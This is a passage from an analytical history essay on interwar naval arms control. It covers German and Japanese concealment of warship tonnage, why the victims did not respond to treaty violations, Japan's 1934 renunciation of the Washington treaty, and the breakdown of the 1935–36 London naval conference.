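The main study of these deceptions is *Covert German Rearmament, 1919–1939* (1984) by Barton Whaley, a historian of military deception. According to Gordon's *Long-Term Deception* (2018), Whaley divided the story into three periods. Until 1926 Germany evaded Allied inspectors, and from 1927 to 1935 it rearmed with no inspectors in the country. After 1935 it also bluffed, exaggerating the strength it had previously hidden. The air force repainted transport aircraft to look like new bombers and flew them in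 mass displays. Germany was therefore overstating its air power while understating the weight of its ships, so a rival could not correct German figures by adjusting them all in the same direction.

Dodge draws on Whaley to describe what the British believed about the *Bismarck*'s displacement. Before the war, the director of naval construction suggested that German designers were perhaps not under pressure to be very accurate. The British began to suspect how large the error was only in 1941, when they sank the ship and interrogated survivors. The Admiralty at first rejected its own intelligence officers' estimates, and accepted the truth only seventeen months after the sinking, when the Soviet navy handed over its estimate.

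The British lacked access to some information, but they also analysed poorly what they had. They knew how many large ships Germany was building but were wrong about how heavy each one was.

### Germany's record under the 1935 agreement

In 1937 a second Anglo-German agreement added the 1936 limits on ship size to the 35 per cent ratio. Germany stayed within the overall ratio but broke the size limits. Its fleet was still well below 35 per cent when Hitler renounced the agreement on 28 April 1939. Naval experts on both sides had expected Germany to take until about 1942 to reach that figure, so the overall ratio had not yet required Germany to give up any ships.

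In heavy cruisers, though, the ships' true weights would have broken the ratio too. Britain's limit for these ships under the 1930 treaty was 146,800 tons, so Germany's 35 per cent share was 51,380 tons. Germany planned five heavy cruisers, which fitted within that share at the declared 10,000 tons each. At the *Admiral Hipper*'s true weight, they would have come to 72,375 tons, or about 49 per cent of the British limit. The press accepted the declared weights. In November 1937, the United Press Association's *German Navy* repeated them and concluded that the German programme conformed to the ratio.

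Germany had lied about these ships and was building them in breach of the limits, but none entered service before the agreement ended, so it could not have used them against Britain in that time. According to Navypedia, the *Admiral Hipper* was completed on 29 April 1939, the day after Hitler renounced the agreement. The *Bismarck* was completed more than a year later.

Germany followed the agreement more closely on submarines. In December 1938 it used its right to exceed 45 per cent of the British total and announced that it would build up to parity. When Hitler renounced the agreement four months later, he was not giving lawful notice as Japan had done, because the agreement described the ratio as permanent. Germany had also begun to withhold information about its shipbuilding.

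Britain may still have gained from the agreement. It applied the ratio to each type of ship, which encouraged Germany to build a smaller copy of the British fleet, with battleships and carriers. British planners were more afraid of a navy designed to attack merchant shipping. *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography* summarises Joseph Maiolo's 1998 book as arguing that Hitler ignored the advice of his naval staff and so unintentionally helped Britain. On this view, the kind of fleet Germany built mattered more than the extra weight of its ships.

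The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency study went further and cleared Germany of breaking the agreement, reporting that evidence did not support the charge at the Nuremberg trials that Germany had built capital ships above the agreed size. The study appeared in 1968, sixteen years before Whaley's, and later figures contradict its conclusion about ship sizes. NavWeaps puts the *Bismarck* 7,600 tons over the limit, more than Whaley's figure of 6,700.

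NavWeaps also reports that Heinrich Schlüter, one of the *Bismarck*'s designers, wanted the side armour to extend deeper below the waterline. He could not have this because the ship was already far over the limit and others were proposing to make it lighter. So the limit may have somewhat influenced the design even though Germany was ignoring it.

### Iklé's question

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought the arms control debate focused too much on catching violators. Iklé (1960) argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that the risk of detection deters a government only if it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains from a violation. A year later he titled an article on this point "After Detection—What?"

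Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, explains that Iklé distinguished two military responses to a treaty violation. A restorative response returns both sides to where they would have been without the treaty. A punitive response leaves the violator worse off than that. Iklé described restoration as "heads you lose, tails we're even" and thought it was a poor deterrent, because the violator gains if nobody responds and otherwise loses nothing.

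A little algebra shows why the response matters as much as the detection. Let *p* be the chance that a victim detects a violation and *r* the chance that it responds once it has. If it does not respond, the cheat gains *g*. If it does, the cheat loses that gain and pays a penalty *c*. Cheating does not pay if

prc ≥ (1 − pr)g.

If the chance of detection is 90 per cent and the victim always responds, a penalty worth 11 per cent of the gain is enough to deter cheating. If the victim responds only one time in five, at the same detection rate, the penalty must exceed four and a half times the gain. A purely restorative response carries no penalty (*c* is zero), so cheating pays unless both detection and response are certain.

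A state that cheats gains the same advantage whether its victim is slow to detect the violation or hesitates to respond for political reasons. Good intelligence does not deter cheating if the victim never responds.

### Why governments did not respond

Italy provides the clearest example. In August 1936 the *Zara*-class cruiser *Gorizia* went into dock at Gibraltar after an explosion on board, and British dockyard staff could see that the ship was well above the 10,000-ton limit. Britain did not make an issue of it. It was trying to repair relations with Italy after the crisis over Ethiopia, and the treaty had only four months left to run.

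Iklé had anticipated this reason. Roberts recounts that he expected an injured country might not want to endanger long-term policies that seemed more promising than responding to a past evasion. Britain in the late 1930s had possible enemies in Europe and the Pacific and wanted to avoid fighting them all at once. A quarrel over 1,500 tons in an Italian cruiser would have worked against that aim.

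The available penalties were also too severe. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency study notes that the ultimate sanction for breaking the Versailles treaty was to occupy German territory. Britain in particular often thought this out of proportion to the offence, and the Allies used sanctions less and less. In the naval treaties, a violation by one party traditionally released the others. Release would have been a reasonable response to an extra battleship, but using it in response to an overweight cruiser meant giving up limits that Japan, Italy or Germany were mostly still keeping.

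Roberts points out that later arms treaties created standing bodies, such as the commission the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1972, to deal with smaller complaints. The interwar naval powers had ordinary diplomacy and, after 1936, rules for consultation, but no agreed penalty for slightly exceeding the limits. A standing body does not guarantee a response either, because governments must still be willing to act.

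A punitive response would have been expensive. Iklé wrote that a government that wants to deter violations has to be ready for a "double sacrifice": higher defence spending and the risk of a faster arms race. Britain was badly placed to make it because years with few orders had closed shipyards. The Admiralty valued limits on its rivals partly because Britain could not build quickly. The battleship holiday had thus weakened Britain's ability to respond to cheating, which supports the realist complaint.

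The political motives that Dodge emphasises were probably present too, but they explain the German case better than the Italian or Japanese ones. The simpler explanation for why governments did not accuse Japan over its cruisers is that they had weak evidence. An accuser would have had to explain how it knew the weight of a ship it had never inspected, and the United States might have had to defend its own 36,000-ton carriers.

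Britain responded to one set of violations it had detected by changing the rules. Germany was already building submarines, which Versailles prohibited, when British ministers agreed to the 1935 ratio. They reasoned that since nobody was prepared to stop German rearmament by force, a limit that Germany accepted was better than one it ignored. Whaley, whom Dodge quotes, concluded that German leaders saw the former Allies' failure to act as impotence, and that this was "a spur to ever more audacious infractions". The excess weight of German ships did grow, from at most about 23 per cent in the *Deutschland* class to 45 per cent in the *Admiral Hipper*. But Hitler had come to power in between, and he might have been just as audacious against firmer opponents.

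### Whether the excess weight mattered

The best argument for not responding to the violations is that they were too small to be worth a crisis. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency study concluded that even the treaties with the most violations did not suddenly change the balance of power. It attributes American weakness in the Pacific to the failure to build what the treaties allowed.

Japan exceeded the limits on heavy cruisers by about 12,000 tons. Counting all four *Mogami* ships at their final weight raises the excess to about 22,000 tons, or 6 per cent of everything the 1930 treaty allowed Japan in cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The United States left over 50,000 tons of its carrier allowance unused, more than twice the tonnage Japan gained in these classes by cheating.

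However, total tonnage understates the advantage gained by cheating. A cruiser of 10,000 tons needs most of that weight for its hull, engines and basic equipment. An extra 1,000 tons can go almost entirely into armour and weapons, so a ship that is a tenth heavier may be more than a tenth stronger in battle. That extra strength would have mattered to the crew of a cruiser that met the *Admiral Hipper*, even though the overall balance was unchanged.

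Iklé argued that even a militarily minor violation should change how the injured country sees the violator's intentions. This advice would have been useful with Germany, whose false declarations were deliberate and large. It would have been less useful with Japan in the 1920s, when party governments were in office and some of the excess came from designers who underestimated how much their ships would weigh. Britain and the United States could not judge a rival's intentions from excess weight alone.

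### Realist and institutionalist predictions about cheating

Realists who think treaties do harm expected revisionist states to cheat and other states to respond slowly. This prediction fits the evidence well. Only Japan, Italy and Germany secretly exceeded the limits by large amounts, and no government penalised any of them. The main difficulty is timing, because Japan began its first overweight cruisers in the 1920s, long before its government set out to overturn the treaties.

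The claim that treaties do nothing fits the evidence less well. Japan cheated by a tenth on cruisers, but it adapted the *Mogami* class to the gun rules and waited until 1937, after the treaty had expired, to begin the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the permitted size. It would have had no reason to do either if the limits had been irrelevant.

Institutionalists expected states to cheat where they could hide it, and the navies did. They falsified the weight of ships, which foreigners could not measure, and were much more careful about the number of battleships, which anyone could count. But institutionalists also rely on the threat of losing later cooperation to deter cheating. Britain went on negotiating with Italy after the *Gorizia* had been in a British dock, so that threat cannot have been very strong for small violations. It may have been real for large ones. No party tested it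 by secretly starting an extra battleship, perhaps because each expected the others to see it and build in reply.

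## Why Japan renounced the Washington treaty in 1934

Japan secretly exceeded some of the treaty's smaller limits, but it ended the treaty openly and according to its terms. No party could leave before the end of 1936, so the notice Japan gave on 29 December 1934 shows only that it left as soon as the treaty allowed. The notice does not show when Japanese leaders stopped wanting to stay, which is more useful to know.

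Japan turned against the Washington treaty quite late. *Japan's Status-Driven Restraint Despite Racial Humiliation, 1921–1936* (Oh, 2025) recounts that in September 1928 a Japanese navy committee reported a majority view that the Washington system had benefited Japan. In 1930 Japan agreed to extend the ban on new battleships, though it could have refused. By September 1934 the cabinet had decided to leave the treaty. Historians therefore have to explain a change of policy that took about four years.

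### From the London treaty to the notice

The dispute began with the London treaty of 1930. Katō Kanji, then chief of the Naval General Staff, wanted 70 per cent of American strength in heavy cruisers, but the compromise gave Japan about 60. Prime Minister Hamaguchi took the matter to Emperor Hirohito, who told him to make "every effort" to conclude a treaty, according to the U.S. Naval Institute history. The National Diet Library notes that Katō seemed at one point to accept the compromise but then tried to appeal to the emperor against it.

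The dispute over cruiser limits became a constitutional one. The 1889 constitution gave the emperor supreme command of the armed forces, and the chiefs of staff advised him on it without going through the cabinet. A separate article let him set the peacetime size of the forces, which ministers considered their responsibility because it involved budgets and treaties. Opponents of the London treaty claimed that the government had infringed the right of supreme command by accepting limits over the chief of staff's objection. If they were correct, no Japanese government could sign a naval treaty that the admirals opposed.

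Hamaguchi won at first. Oh describes a crowd at Tokyo Station cheering the returning delegates in June 1930, while newspapers dismissed the navy's complaints as special pleading. The Privy Council approved the treaty after the emperor and Prince Saionji, the last of the elder statesmen, helped the government. But a gunman shot Hamaguchi six weeks later, and the Depression soon turned much of the public against the politicians who had cut spending and signed treaties.

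In early 1932 members of a nationalist society murdered the former finance minister Inoue Junnosuke and a director of the Mitsui bank. On 15 May young naval officers and army cadets killed Prime Minister Inukai Tsuyoshi. The officers received light sentences, and many Japanese regarded them as heroes. Takahashi Sankichi, the vice chief of the Naval General Staff and a confidant of Katō Kanji, argued that the navy had to placate its angry young officers. He used this argument to shift power to the General Staff from the Navy Ministry, which had run treaty policy.

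The navy minister, Ōsumi Mineo, forced moderate senior officers out of the service in 1933 and 1934. Officers who had supported the London treaty also faced threats from outside the navy. Time's *All Honorable Men* describes a student who arrived with a dagger in his sleeve at the door of Admiral Takarabe Takeshi, who had helped negotiate the treaty. The magazine reported that most other naval officers considered Takarabe a traitor.

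In July 1934 a corruption scandal brought down the government, and Okada Keisuke, a retired admiral from the navy's moderate wing, became prime minister. That month, according to the United Press Association's *Naval Policy*, a conference of naval leaders approved Ōsumi's policy of abolishing the ratios. Hattori's *War and Diplomacy in Modern Japan* (2025) dates the Okada cabinet's decision to end the treaty to 7 September. JACAR's archive catalogue entry *Resolution of Privy Council* (1934) dates the council's resolution on the notice to 19 December. Naval authorities "joyfully" sent the news by wireless to squadrons and bases, according to the Waikato Times' *Washington Treaty* (1934). The ambassador in Washington delivered the notice on 29 December.

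### Expansion in China

The historians James Crowley and Stephen Pelz link the exit to Japan's ambitions on the Asian mainland. If Japan meant to dominate China against American wishes, it had to be able to keep the American fleet out of the western Pacific, and its admirals did not think 60 per cent was enough.

The timing fits, since Japan's policy hardened after the army seized Manchuria in September 1931, and naval policymakers themselves linked naval policy to Manchuria. Ōsumi's programme of July 1934 called for ending the ratios, adopting a naval policy for Manchukuo (the state Japan had set up in Manchuria), and keeping the Pacific islands that Japan held under mandate. The same month, the foreign minister, Hirota, proposed a non-aggression pact with Britain and the United States, but Hattori found that Hirota told his ambassador in London to prevent the pact from restricting Japan's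 position in East Asia. Grew, the American ambassador, wrote that some in the army, the navy and the patriotic societies had larger ambitions, hoping eventually to dominate the Philippines, Siam and the Dutch East Indies as well as China.

The Washington treaty had not stopped Japan from taking Manchuria. Its freeze on Pacific bases even made further expansion safer, because it kept the United States from fortifying Guam and the Philippines. By ending the treaty, Japan gave up that protection in the waters it wanted to control.

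The army's attitude is also hard to explain. The war minister, Araki Sadao, told an American reporter in August 1933 that international accords had never helped Japan when it was in need, according to the United Press Association's *Frank Interview*. But the U.S. Naval Institute history says that the navy ignored warnings from generals and diplomats about provoking foreign hostility and an arms race. If the needs of expansion had made the limits intolerable, the generals should have been pressing the admirals to leave the treaty.

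### American rebuilding

Japanese planners assumed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific would need to be at least 50 per cent stronger than the defender. If Japan's fleet were limited to 60 per cent of the American fleet's strength, the American fleet would be 67 per cent stronger than Japan's, enough to attack. A 70 per cent ratio would reduce that advantage to 43 per cent, below the threshold. Katō Kanji and his colleagues therefore cared greatly about the difference between the two ratios.

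In the early 1930s Japan was safer than the treaty ratios implied, because the United States had not yet built all the heavy cruisers and carriers the treaties allowed. After Congress passed the Vinson-Trammell Act in March 1934, Japanese officers could see that the United States might soon build up to its treaty limits. Realists consider such an expected loss of relative power a standard reason to abandon a treaty.

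But leaving the treaty removed the limit on how much the Americans could build. If the United States had enlarged its fleet by half, from 100 units to 150, Japan would have had to go from 60 units to 105 to raise its ratio from 60 per cent to 70. That meant building nine tons for every ten the Americans built. Grew reported that Admiral Kobayashi Seizō, a possible successor to Ōsumi, told the American naval attaché in June 1935 that Japan could not compete in such a race and did not want to.

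Grew thought the Japanese had assumed the opposite. In a December 1934 dispatch, he wrote that Japan's naval policy rested on a belief that the United States would never build up to treaty strength, because of its pacifists, the Depression and the record of two administrations. Perhaps some officers feared the American programme while others expected Congress to abandon it. But fear of American shipbuilding is by itself a better reason to seek a tighter treaty than to leave one.

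### Katō Kanji and the fleet faction

Asada (1993), in *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty*, looks for the cause inside the navy. Using Japanese naval records, he traces growing opposition to arms limitation during the 1920s, especially among officers of the Naval General Staff, and shows how it led to the violent clash over the London treaty. On this view, the navy's leadership changed more than Japan's circumstances did. Katō Kanji had wanted at least 70 per cent since 1921. By 1934 his allies held many of the most important posts, and many of the officers who had overruled him were gone.

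The fleet faction had become so strong that even a cabinet under Okada, a moderate admiral, agreed to end the treaty two months after it took office. Yoshida Shigeru, a former deputy foreign minister, told Grew, the American ambassador, that Saionji had chosen Okada because he wanted the next naval conference to succeed, and because Okada had helped the London treaty through a crisis in 1930. According to Grew, Yoshida also said that Okada and Hirota thought much alike, and that even Ōsumi was not far from them but had to placate a group of "intransigent Admirals". Yoshida was trying to reassure the Americans, so he may have exaggerated the moderates' strength.

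Fatton (2017), in *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan’s 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System*, doubts that the admirals acted irrationally. The navy's job was to oppose arms control that it thought endangered the country, and the government's job was to weigh this advice against diplomacy. Fatton blames flaws in civil-military relations that dated from the nineteenth century and gave the navy far too much political influence. In a later book, Fatton adds that the navy used this influence to convince policymakers that the United States was inherently hostile to Japan.

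The two factions were less clearly divided than their names suggest. Before the Geneva conference of 1927, Ōsumi, then at the Navy Ministry, called anything below 70 per cent unacceptable, while Nomura Kichisaburō of the General Staff thought 60 per cent would be enough. The purge was also incomplete. In June 1935 Grew could still name four high-ranking admirals, including Nomura and Kobayashi, who hoped to moderate the navy's demands. He suspected that Ōsumi had sided with the hardliners partly to keep order in the fleet.

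Asada's explanation is strongest on how the decision came about, but it does not by itself explain why men who had lost the argument in 1922 and 1930 won it in 1934. Oh attributes this to the Depression, which discredited the whole programme of sound money, party government and friendship with the Western powers. The assassinations then made it dangerous to defend that programme in public.

The navy also tried to shape public opinion. *Return to great power competition* (2022), a study of its publicity, finds that the navy lost control of the debate after the London conference and the seizure of Manchuria, and tried to regain it from mid-1933 by issuing large numbers of booklets and pamphlets. The navy had therefore helped create the popular anger that ministers cited in 1934. Some of the propaganda was contradictory. Grew noticed that the press insisted that Japan could not defend itself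 with less than naval equality, while boasting that the Japanese navy could already beat the American one.

### Competition with the army for money

Armaments took 47.8 per cent of Japanese government spending in 1920 and 28.4 per cent in 1930, according to figures cited by Oh. Grew reported that the army and navy were again taking about 47 per cent, roughly a billion yen, in the 1935–36 budget. The army had a war of conquest to pay for and no treaty to limit its size. The navy could claim money for new ships only up to well-known treaty limits, which the finance ministry could cite when it refused more.

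After the London treaty, the navy demanded about 500 million yen to make up for the restrictions and refused to go below 378 million. It also wanted the prestige that the army had won in Manchuria. The Dutch minister in Tokyo told Grew that the navy was so anxious to emulate the army and keep its standing with the public that it might seize Guam. Grew thought this unlikely, but he did not dismiss the motive.

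Army generals warned against a naval race because a bigger navy would compete with the army for steel, oil and tax revenue. This explanation also fits the timing, since military spending rose sharply after 1931.

Much of this is inference, though, and some comes from foreign diplomats who had never seen the navy's private papers. The 1930 dispute also shows that admirals could get money from a treaty by demanding compensation for accepting it. A wish for bigger budgets explains the navy's aims better than it explains the cabinet's agreement. However, the finance ministry was less able to refuse than it had been in the 1920s, because government spending had since helped revive Japan's economy.

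### Resentment of the inferior ratio

The political scientist Steven Ward argues that Japan turned against the existing order because its leaders and public came to believe that the white powers would never treat it as an equal. In 1919 the British and American delegations had blocked a Japanese proposal to write racial equality into the League's covenant, and in 1924 Congress banned Japanese immigration. Japan's ambassador in London, Matsudaira Tsuneo, told an American delegate in 1934 that hostility to the ratio came from resentment of the immigration law. President Roosevelt called this a "smoke screen". Oh's main objection is that Japan showed no sign of leaving after either insult and signed another unequal treaty in 1930. This objection is slightly unfair to Ward, because Japan could not have left the 1922 treaty before 1936, though it could have stayed away from Geneva in 1927, as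 France and Italy did. Ward also accepts that the Depression and Manchuria mattered, so resentment may explain what Japan asked for better than it explains the timing. In September 1934 Hirota wanted the ratio abolished but said that Japan did not intend to build a navy equal to Britain's or America's, according to Neville's telegram, *The Chargé in Japan (Neville) to the Secretary of State*. If Japan did not mean to use a right to equality, that right would have mattered more to its pride than to its defence.

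### Secret super-battleships

Hirota's assurance is also consistent with a more calculating explanation. Japan could not build as many ships as the United States, but without the treaty's size limit it might build a few giant ones, such as the *Yamato* with its 18-inch guns, that could outfight any existing battleship. If Japan kept the design secret, the United States would need years to build comparable ships, and they would be too wide for the Panama Canal's locks.

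This would explain why a poorer country wanted to end limits on a richer one. According to press reports relayed by Ambassador Grew, the navy minister told party politicians in December 1936 that the new building programme aimed at a fleet suited to Japan's circumstances rather than equality in numbers. The following year Japan was the only major naval power still opposing a 14-inch limit on battleship guns, according to the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*.

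The timing suggests that the plan for giant battleships was a result of the decision to leave the treaty rather than its cause. The Naval General Staff asked for designs in October 1934, a month after the cabinet had decided to leave. Officers had discussed such ships earlier, so the idea may have encouraged them to press for an exit. But in September Hirota told Neville that he hoped for a limit on the size of future warships and for smaller replacements for old battleships, which would be odd if the ministers had voted to leave in order to build giant ones. Either he was deceiving the Americans or the navy had not told him what it wanted to build. The prospect of giant battleships did not persuade Kobayashi either, and in 1935 he still thought Japan would lose a naval race.

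### Comparing the explanations

Each explanation predicts something different about when Japan's leaders turned against the treaty, who resisted, and whether a 70 per cent ratio would have satisfied them.

| Explanation | When Tokyo should turn | Who should object | Would 70 per cent be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion in China | After September 1931 | Diplomats and financiers, but not generals | Perhaps, until Japan's aims grew |
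| American rebuilding | 1933–34 | Those who feared an unlimited race more | Probably |
| Fleet faction | As its members gained power, 1932–34 | The remaining treaty faction | In 1930, perhaps |
| Competition with the army | As army spending rose after 1931 | The army and the finance ministry | Only if it brought more money |
| Resentment | After 1919 or 1924 | Few people | No, only equality |
| Super-battleships | When the ships seemed practical | Those who expected the Americans to copy them | No, because the size limit would remain |

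The known objectors to renunciation were diplomats, generals and some admirals. This fits a navy acting in its own interest better than a nation following an agreed plan of conquest. The dates show that resentment alone was not enough to cause the renunciation, but they do little to distinguish between the other explanations, because so much changed in Japan between 1931 and 1934.

A better ratio in 1930 might have made a difference. A full 70 per cent of the American heavy cruiser allowance would have been 126,000 tons, only 17,600 more than Japan received. This gap, less than the weight of two cruisers, bitterly divided Japan's navy. Closing it would have deprived Katō Kanji of his best argument, although the Depression and the Manchurian crisis would still have occurred.

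By 1934 a higher ratio would probably not have satisfied Japan. It was asking for a common upper limit for all three fleets, and in October Matsudaira said that any treaty commitment to stay below that limit would be a disguised ratio. Grew expected Japan to compromise once the United States had built its full allowance. Japan never accepted a ratio again, but the United States was still below treaty strength when the limits expired, so his prediction was never tested.

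The explanations based on expansion, American rebuilding and super-battleships all fit realism, since they begin with power and conflicting aims. Institutionalists can also accept expansion, because they never claimed that a treaty could restrain a state whose aims had changed. So expansion, the explanation most often given for Japan's exit, does little to settle their dispute.

Neither school explains the fleet faction's rise or its competition with the army. Mearsheimer treats a state as a single actor that seeks to survive, and Keohane and Martin also reason mostly about what states want. In Tokyo the navy, the army and the finance ministry wanted different things, and which of them won depended partly on who was willing to commit murder. Japan had the same ocean and much the same American rival in 1930, when Hamaguchi judged a treaty safer than an arms race. This weakens the reply a realist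 might make, that outside pressure was bound to bring the hardliners to power eventually. If Hamaguchi's colleagues had still controlled the navy in 1934, Japan might well have stayed in the Washington treaty.

The most convincing account therefore combines several of these causes. The Depression and the conquest of Manchuria discredited the politicians who had accepted the limits, and violence and the purge put their opponents in charge of naval policy. Those officers feared American rebuilding, but they underrated it and hoped to offset it with better ships.

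### Whether the treaties strengthened their opponents

The fleet faction's main belief predated the treaties. In June 1921, before the Washington invitation reached Tokyo, a naval committee resolved that Japan "absolutely requires" 70 per cent of American strength. But the treaty of 1922 turned a planning figure into a public grievance. Anyone could see that Japan's three was less than America's five, but few people could judge how much the freeze on Pacific bases was worth to Japan. According to the U.S. Naval Institute history, years of bargaining had made navies into measures of safety and status by 1936.

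The conferences also gave the fleet faction regular occasions to campaign. After losing in 1922, its supporters could prepare for the conferences of 1927, 1930 and 1935. Institutionalists expect repeated negotiations to encourage cooperation, but these negotiations also reopened the dispute in Japan over the most humiliating part of the bargain every few years.

The 1930 London treaty did the most damage to support for arms control within the Japanese navy. Hamaguchi got good terms, but only by overruling Katō Kanji, the chief of the Naval General Staff, and relying on the emperor. Katō's allies could then say that civilians had usurped the right of command, which offended many officers who had no strong opinion about cruisers. The treaty also identified the moderates to rivals who wanted to remove them, because the moderates had publicly endorsed it.

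Yet the treaties had helped the moderates for most of the previous decade. They let Katō Tomosaburō escape a building programme that Japan could not afford, and they gave later governments a reason to refuse the navy money. Without them, the fleet faction could have pointed to new American battleships every year, which might have won it more supporters than a ratio did. The 1922 treaty probably helped the moderates more than the fleet faction, but once the Depression had begun, the 1930 treaty helped the fleet faction more.

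Japan's renunciation of the treaty is a problem for realists who say that treaties merely reflect power, because an agreement that changed the balance between factions in Tokyo also changed what Japan did. It is equally a problem for institutionalists, whose case for the treaties depends on information and mutual restraint between governments. Japan's government had plenty of information about the American navy in 1930, but it lost control of the policy because it could not make its own admirals accept the agreement.

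## Why the London conference of 1935–36 failed

Japan's notice of December 1934 ended the old treaty without ruling out a new one, and Japanese diplomats kept saying that they wanted one. British, American and Japanese negotiators had already spent months in London that year trying to reach an agreement. Those talks failed, and so did the formal conference that opened in December 1935, although none of the three governments was eager to pay for a naval race.

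### The proposals and the objections to them

Japan wanted a common upper limit on the total tonnage of each navy. It hoped to set the limit low enough that even Japan would have to scrap ships, with small adjustments for countries that had special needs. Norman Davis, who led the American delegation, thought this was still a ratio with different numbers. According to a text in the online archive ibiblio, he later told a Senate committee that the proposal would change the ratio from 5:5:3 to 3:3:3 or 5:5:5.

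The United States wanted to keep the existing ratios. In June 1934 President Roosevelt called for renewing the treaties for at least ten years and cutting every navy by 20 per cent. In capital ships that would have meant 420,000 tons for the United States and 252,000 for Japan, leaving Japan at 60 per cent of the American tonnage.

Britain wanted more but smaller ships. As Hall recounts, the head of the navy, Admiral Chatfield, proposed in March 1934 that the fleet should be able to face Japan and the strongest European navy at once. British negotiators then asked for 70 cruisers, up from 50, and for qualitative limits of 25,000 tons on new battleships and 7,000 tons on new cruisers. Because Britain needed many ships, it was at a disadvantage when rivals built large ones. In 1933 the United States had ordered four 10,000-ton cruisers with 6-inch guns and refused a British request to make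 them smaller, so Britain enlarged its next cruisers to 8,900 tons.

The British figures "greatly surprised and shocked" the American delegates. They had come to defend the ratio against Japan, and Hall found that nobody in Washington had considered that Britain, facing new dangers in two oceans, might ask for a larger fleet. Accepting British increases would make it harder to refuse Japanese ones. The State Department concluded that if increases were unavoidable, it would be better for the limits to end.

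In November 1934 Britain proposed what its ministers called a middle course. The preamble of a new treaty would recognise that all three countries had equal rights, and each government would promise to follow a building programme close to existing levels.

| Proposal | Made by | Objections |
|---|---|---|
| Common upper limit | Japan | Britain and the United States said equal navies would leave them less secure than Japan |
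| Existing ratios, with a 20 per cent cut | United States | Japan rejected any inferior ratio; Britain wanted more cruisers |
| Equal rights in principle, with binding building programmes | Britain | Japan did not want to be bound; the United States did not want to reward Japan for ending the treaty |
| Limits on the size and guns of ships only | Britain | Japan wanted a free choice of ship types unless there were limits on totals; the United States at first thought this abandoned the point of naval limitation |

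The American objection to the middle course was mostly tactical. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation in the Prime Minister's Office* (1934), Davis told British ministers that Japan's militarists would treat any concession as a victory, and that it was essential to let the Japanese "go home with nothing in their pockets". Robert Craigie, the Foreign Office's naval negotiator, thought that an open Anglo-American front would weaken the moderates in Tokyo, who could otherwise warn that extreme demands would create such a front.

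British and Japanese negotiators then discussed basing a treaty on building programmes for 1937–42. Britain asked to see the American programme too, but the United States refused to discuss it, according to the telegram summaries in the Office of the Historian's *List of Papers*. The talks stopped on 19 December, ten days before Japan gave notice. The most promising proposal therefore never included figures for all three navies.

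### What equal navies would have meant

*The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State* argued that equal navies do not give equal security, because a country's defence also depends on its army, its coastline, its distance from other powers and the territory it has to protect. As a rough illustration, suppose the British and American fleets are 100 each, Britain keeps 35 at home to match the fleet it allowed Germany in 1935, and the United States keeps 20 in the Atlantic. Britain then has 65 left to use elsewhere, and the United States has 80.

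| Japan's limit | Britain in the Pacific against Japan | United States in the Pacific against Japan |
|---|---:|---:|
| 60 per cent | 65 to 60 | 80 to 60 |
| 70 per cent | 65 to 70 | 80 to 70 |
| Common upper limit | 65 to 100 | 80 to 100 |

The old ratio gave Britain just enough to meet Chatfield's standard, so even 70 per cent for Japan would have been too much. A lower common limit would not have helped. If all three fleets had been cut to 60, Germany's share would have been 21, leaving Britain 39 to send against Japan's 60. Other countries could also have claimed the limit, and Lord Monsell, the navy's civilian head, warned that it might encourage small navies to build up to it, according to Papers Past's *Impasse Reached*.

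The American case was weaker. Japanese planners held that an attacker must be 50 percent stronger than the defender. By that rule, a Japanese fleet of 100 could not safely attack an American fleet of 80, so equality alone would not have exposed Hawaii or California. But the United States would have lost any prospect of fighting its way across the Pacific to the Philippines. Under the old ratio it could do so if it brought its whole fleet to the Pacific, where it would have 100 against Japan's 60.

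Japan feared this, and Davis's assurance that the ratio gave every country superiority in its own waters did not address the fear. If the American fleet needed a superiority of one and a half to one, it could come only if the Japanese fleet was less than about 67 per cent of its size. No ratio could satisfy both an American admiral who had to relieve the Philippines and a Japanese admiral who had to stop him.

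### The walkout

When the conference opened on 9 December 1935, Admiral Nagano Osami insisted that the other delegations concede parity before discussing anything else, according to Time's *Naval Conference Dooms Double Barrels*. A month later Japan was asking to discuss other matters first. The Office of the Historian's *List of Papers* for 1936 shows that Japan changed its position because the Foreign Ministry in Tokyo wanted to avoid blame for a breakdown, and Foreign Minister Hirota had overcome the navy's wish to withdraw at once. Ambassador Grew thought the ministry and the navy disagreed about tactics, not aims.

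Britain and the United States now wanted a quick decision. On 14 January 1936, a Japanese delegate said that Japan wanted to leave in the friendliest spirit. The next day, the other delegations rejected the common upper limit and Japan withdrew.

### Whether any deal was possible

Perhaps the talks failed because the United States and Japan both preferred having no treaty to any treaty the other would sign. There is good evidence for this. Stanley Hornbeck, who ran the State Department's Far Eastern division, wrote in 1934 that the United States could view a cancelled conference "with equanimity". Hirota reportedly said that September that Japan had to end the old treaties however far the other powers accepted its proposals. (The next month, as Davis reported, Japan's ambassador in London, Matsudaira, told the British the opposite.)

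A government can prefer no treaty without wanting a naval race, because it may expect the other side to hold back. As Japan's delegation left London, a Japanese spokesman said Japan did not mean to build up to British and American levels, according to Papers Past. Grew calculated that Japan's national debt would soon nearly equal its annual national income, and could not see how it would pay for parity. He expected Tokyo to compromise, and thought Tokyo expected Congress not to build.

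The made-up example of 1921 shows how such expectations can prevent a deal. In that example, a race left Japan at 45 per cent of American strength if Congress paid for ships and at 90 per cent if it did not. Now suppose the two sides no longer agree about what Congress will do. Japan puts the chance that Congress will pay at one in ten, so it expects 85.5 per cent from a race. If it would give up 15 points to avoid the expense, it will accept no less than 70.5. The Americans put the chance at four in five, so they expect a Japanese fleet of 54 per cent. If they would concede 10 points to save money, they will go no higher than 64. Both governments would like to avoid a race, but no ratio is acceptable to both.

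An institutionalist could blame the conference's failure on a lack of information, though not the kind the naval treaties supplied. Each side knew roughly how many ships the other had, but not what it would fund later. The United States refused to discuss its programme, which left Japan unsure of American plans.

### Whether Japan's promises were credible

To get round the problem, Matsudaira told Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, that if the others accepted a common upper limit, Japan would have formal equality but would never build up to the limit.

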